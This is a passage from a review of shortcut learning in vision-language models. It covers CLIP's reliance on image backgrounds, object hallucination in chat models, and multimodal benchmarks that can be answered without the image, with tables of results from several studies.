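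Using a model to choose the best and worst of several backgrounds also exaggerates that model's drop, because some of the differences between backgrounds are due to chance. When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 differently worded sentences for each class instead of using one, the model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

But selection can't explain everything, because CLIP models that played no part in it also did worse on the hard photographs. Wang and colleagues retrieved the 100 pictures closest to each animal's name from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images, and counted how often each background appeared. In their table, the easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of 44 animals. Many of the counts are small, but we would expect this pattern if CLIP had learned the animals' usual surroundings from the web.

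They also give a theoretical reason why captions might not help. In a simplified model with one feature for the object and one for the background, they prove that CLIP's training makes it rely on the background if the two features nearly always occur together and the background feature is strong enough. They also fine-tuned CLIP on images of objects whose background colour usually matched the class. Training with captions was no better than ordinary training with labels at preventing reliance on the background colour, even when the captions named it.

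### Larger models and larger datasets

More data alone made little difference. ViT-B/16's accuracy dropped by 20.9 points on CounterAnimal after training on 400 million captioned pictures and by 20.0 points after training on two billion. When it was trained on two billion pictures from a more carefully filtered collection, the drop was 14.4 points.

Larger networks lost less accuracy between the easy and hard photographs. Among vision transformers trained on the same two billion pictures, accuracy dropped by 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 and 10.6 points for the largest network. But both networks' error rates were 1.9 times as high on the hard photographs as on the easy ones. As on ImageNet-9, the larger network's mistakes were therefore no less concentrated on the unfavourable backgrounds.

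### How much of the drop comes from the background?

Wild animals on different backgrounds may also differ in pose, distance and viewpoint. For example, a flamingo is probably flying if the background is sky and standing if it is water. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) therefore questions whether CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds at all. Its method groups similar patches of a picture, prevents CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much this weakens the picture's match with the class name. The paper calls an error background-driven if the most important patches lie mainly outside the animal.

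CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute nearly the same share to the background in both groups, 6.2% and 7.3%. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was much more common.

This probably understates the effect of the background, because a model can rely on the surroundings even when the map is centred on the animal. For example, the background may determine whether the model labels a jaguar as a jaguar or a cheetah, even though most of the evidence that it is a spotted cat comes from the animal itself.

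In a more controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The test did not include a version in which the editor recreated the usual setting, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the editing rather than the change of setting.

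Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land or water, avoids both problems because its backgrounds were not chosen based on CLIP's errors and every picture is a composite. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP therefore uses backgrounds, though it may do so less than some older classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to misleading cues, including 50 that Neuhaus and colleagues had documented in ImageNet, but worse at handling ambiguous class names and words written in the picture.

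### Chat models that miss or invent objects

A chat model that relies on surroundings may miss a fire hydrant in a warehouse, or report one in a street that has none, which is called object hallucination. *SpurLens* measures both errors. For each object, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 things that often appear nearby, and a detection program ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each one. The researchers then showed the chat models the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking and asked whether the object was in the picture. For each object and model, they reported the cue that made the largest difference.

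The table shows averages for Common Objects in Context, where each group contained 100 photographs. Qwen3.5, from 2026, is the newest of the five models.

| Model | Finds the object, cue present | Finds the object, cue absent | Reports a missing object, cue present | Reports a missing object, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
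| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Reporting only the strongest cue exaggerates these differences. Suppose a model found an object 88% of the time whatever the surroundings. The difference between two groups of 100 photographs would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and the largest of 30 independent differences would average about nine points by chance. The real cues overlap, so chance probably contributes less than that. The researchers also report that the differences clearly exceed those from random rankings, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

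In another experiment, the researchers removed the patches that showed the object, before the image encoder could spread their information to the rest of the picture. On Hard ImageNet, three of the models still reported the object in 32% to 50% of pictures with the strongest cue and in 20% to 37% of those without it. On all-black pictures, they did so at most 7% of the time. The scene evidently contributes a lot to these false reports, although the gap left by the missing patches could also hint at the object's shape.

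Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Telling three models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds made false reports more common when the cue was present. LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking for a general description first reduced the rate to 5.6%, but LLaVA then found only 72.0% of the objects that lacked their usual surroundings, down from 85.2%.

### Answering without the image

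Researchers usually test chat models with questions about pictures, so the closest counterpart to the fragment test is to ask the questions without the pictures. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that many benchmark questions didn't require the picture, and that some test questions had leaked into the models' training data. The paper's new benchmark, MMStar, was built by discarding questions that language models answered correctly without the picture and reviewing the rest by hand. The best of 16 models scored under 60% on MMStar.

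A plain test of this kind shows only what a model can already answer. To measure what a model could learn from patterns in the benchmark, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* proposes training a language model on the benchmark's text. The researchers train on four fifths of the questions and test on the rest, holding out a different fifth each time until the model has answered every question. The scores below are the average probability the model gave to the right option or, for numerical answers, a measure of how close the answer was.

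| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |

Before training, models score close to the 25% expected from guessing on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two look equally safe. Training reveals much stronger patterns in VSI-Bench than in MMStar. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one.

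These patterns can exaggerate the progress of a model that does receive the pictures. The researchers trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement could have come from learning the usual answers. The researchers then removed 54% of the questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The gap between the trained model's scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but it stayed at 12.4 when the same number of questions were removed at random.

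### Newer chat models without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. On six benchmarks, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their ordinary accuracy. This ratio is not corrected for guessing. On a yes/no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, one of the six, a model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy.

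If $a_0$ is accuracy without images, $a_1$ accuracy with them and $c$ chance accuracy, a better measure is the share of the gain over chance that remains,

$$\frac{a_0-c}{a_1-c}.$$

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate it for three models on three benchmarks. They describe MMMU-Pro as having four options per question and the other two benchmarks as having five.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Share of gain over chance |
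|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
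| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The models can therefore answer many questions without the image, even on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had removed questions that earlier text-only models could answer. Asadi and colleagues overstate this when they write that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. By their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA.

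GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Without that warning, it did better in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and worse in five. A test that announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without it. When researchers asked models 200 questions about pictures they never supplied, the models confidently described visual details, instead of mentioning the missing picture, more than 60% of the time on average.

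To build a cleaner comparison, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models in the table had answered correctly without the image. Only 23% to 26% of the questions remained. This filter is too strict, because it also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently on a flawless benchmark with five options, $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the questions would remain. The remaining questions also include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions with the images restored, below the 20% expected from guessing.

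New benchmarks can do better. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model attempted each of 522 visual tasks three times without the picture. It succeeded at least once on 67 tasks but on all three attempts on only four. Repeating the attempts helps to separate lucky guesses from questions whose wording suggests the answer, such as one about what created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, removes either the image or the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) does the same, and also removes both to leave only the answer options.

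### Where the comparison with fragments breaks down

In both kinds of test, models can predict the answer from a part of the input that should not be enough. The clearest parallel to a crop-trained classifier is a small text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the model, as it did when AlexNet and volunteers classified backgrounds, because the model had trained on more than half a million of the benchmark's questions. The result shows that many of those questions can be answered without the X-rays, but it is little evidence of how other models read X-rays.

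But a language model can also answer correctly from general knowledge, without exploiting any flaw in the dataset. It may know how tall refrigerators usually are, or which disease best fits a patient's written history. A classifier trained from scratch on corner crops has no such knowledge. Comparing a language model's scores before and after training on the benchmark's text helps to separate general knowledge from patterns in the questions. On MMMU, larger language models score higher without images but training on the text adds little, which suggests they rely on general knowledge. On VSI-Bench, larger models do no better but training helps a lot, which suggests the trained models rely on patterns in the questions.

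A chat model's training data may also include the benchmark itself. Asadi and colleagues found that merely naming the benchmark in the request raised accuracy, which could mean that the models had learned its patterns or answers from the web. For their X-ray experiment, they reduced this risk by starting from a language model released a year before the benchmark.

Withholding the whole image also can't reveal whether a model uses cues inside it. A model might score no better than chance without the picture and still answer from the background when given one. A fragment test would be needed to find out whether blank corners also help, but none of these studies gave CLIP or a chat model a 20 by 20 pixel crop. Ramos and colleagues showed that CLIP-style encoders retain some traces of the camera, so these encoders might pick up such cues. Testing CLIP, without further training, on ImageNet crops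 from outside the objects' boxes would be especially informative. Success would suggest that the cues also occur on the wider web, as the white backgrounds of catalogue photographs do.
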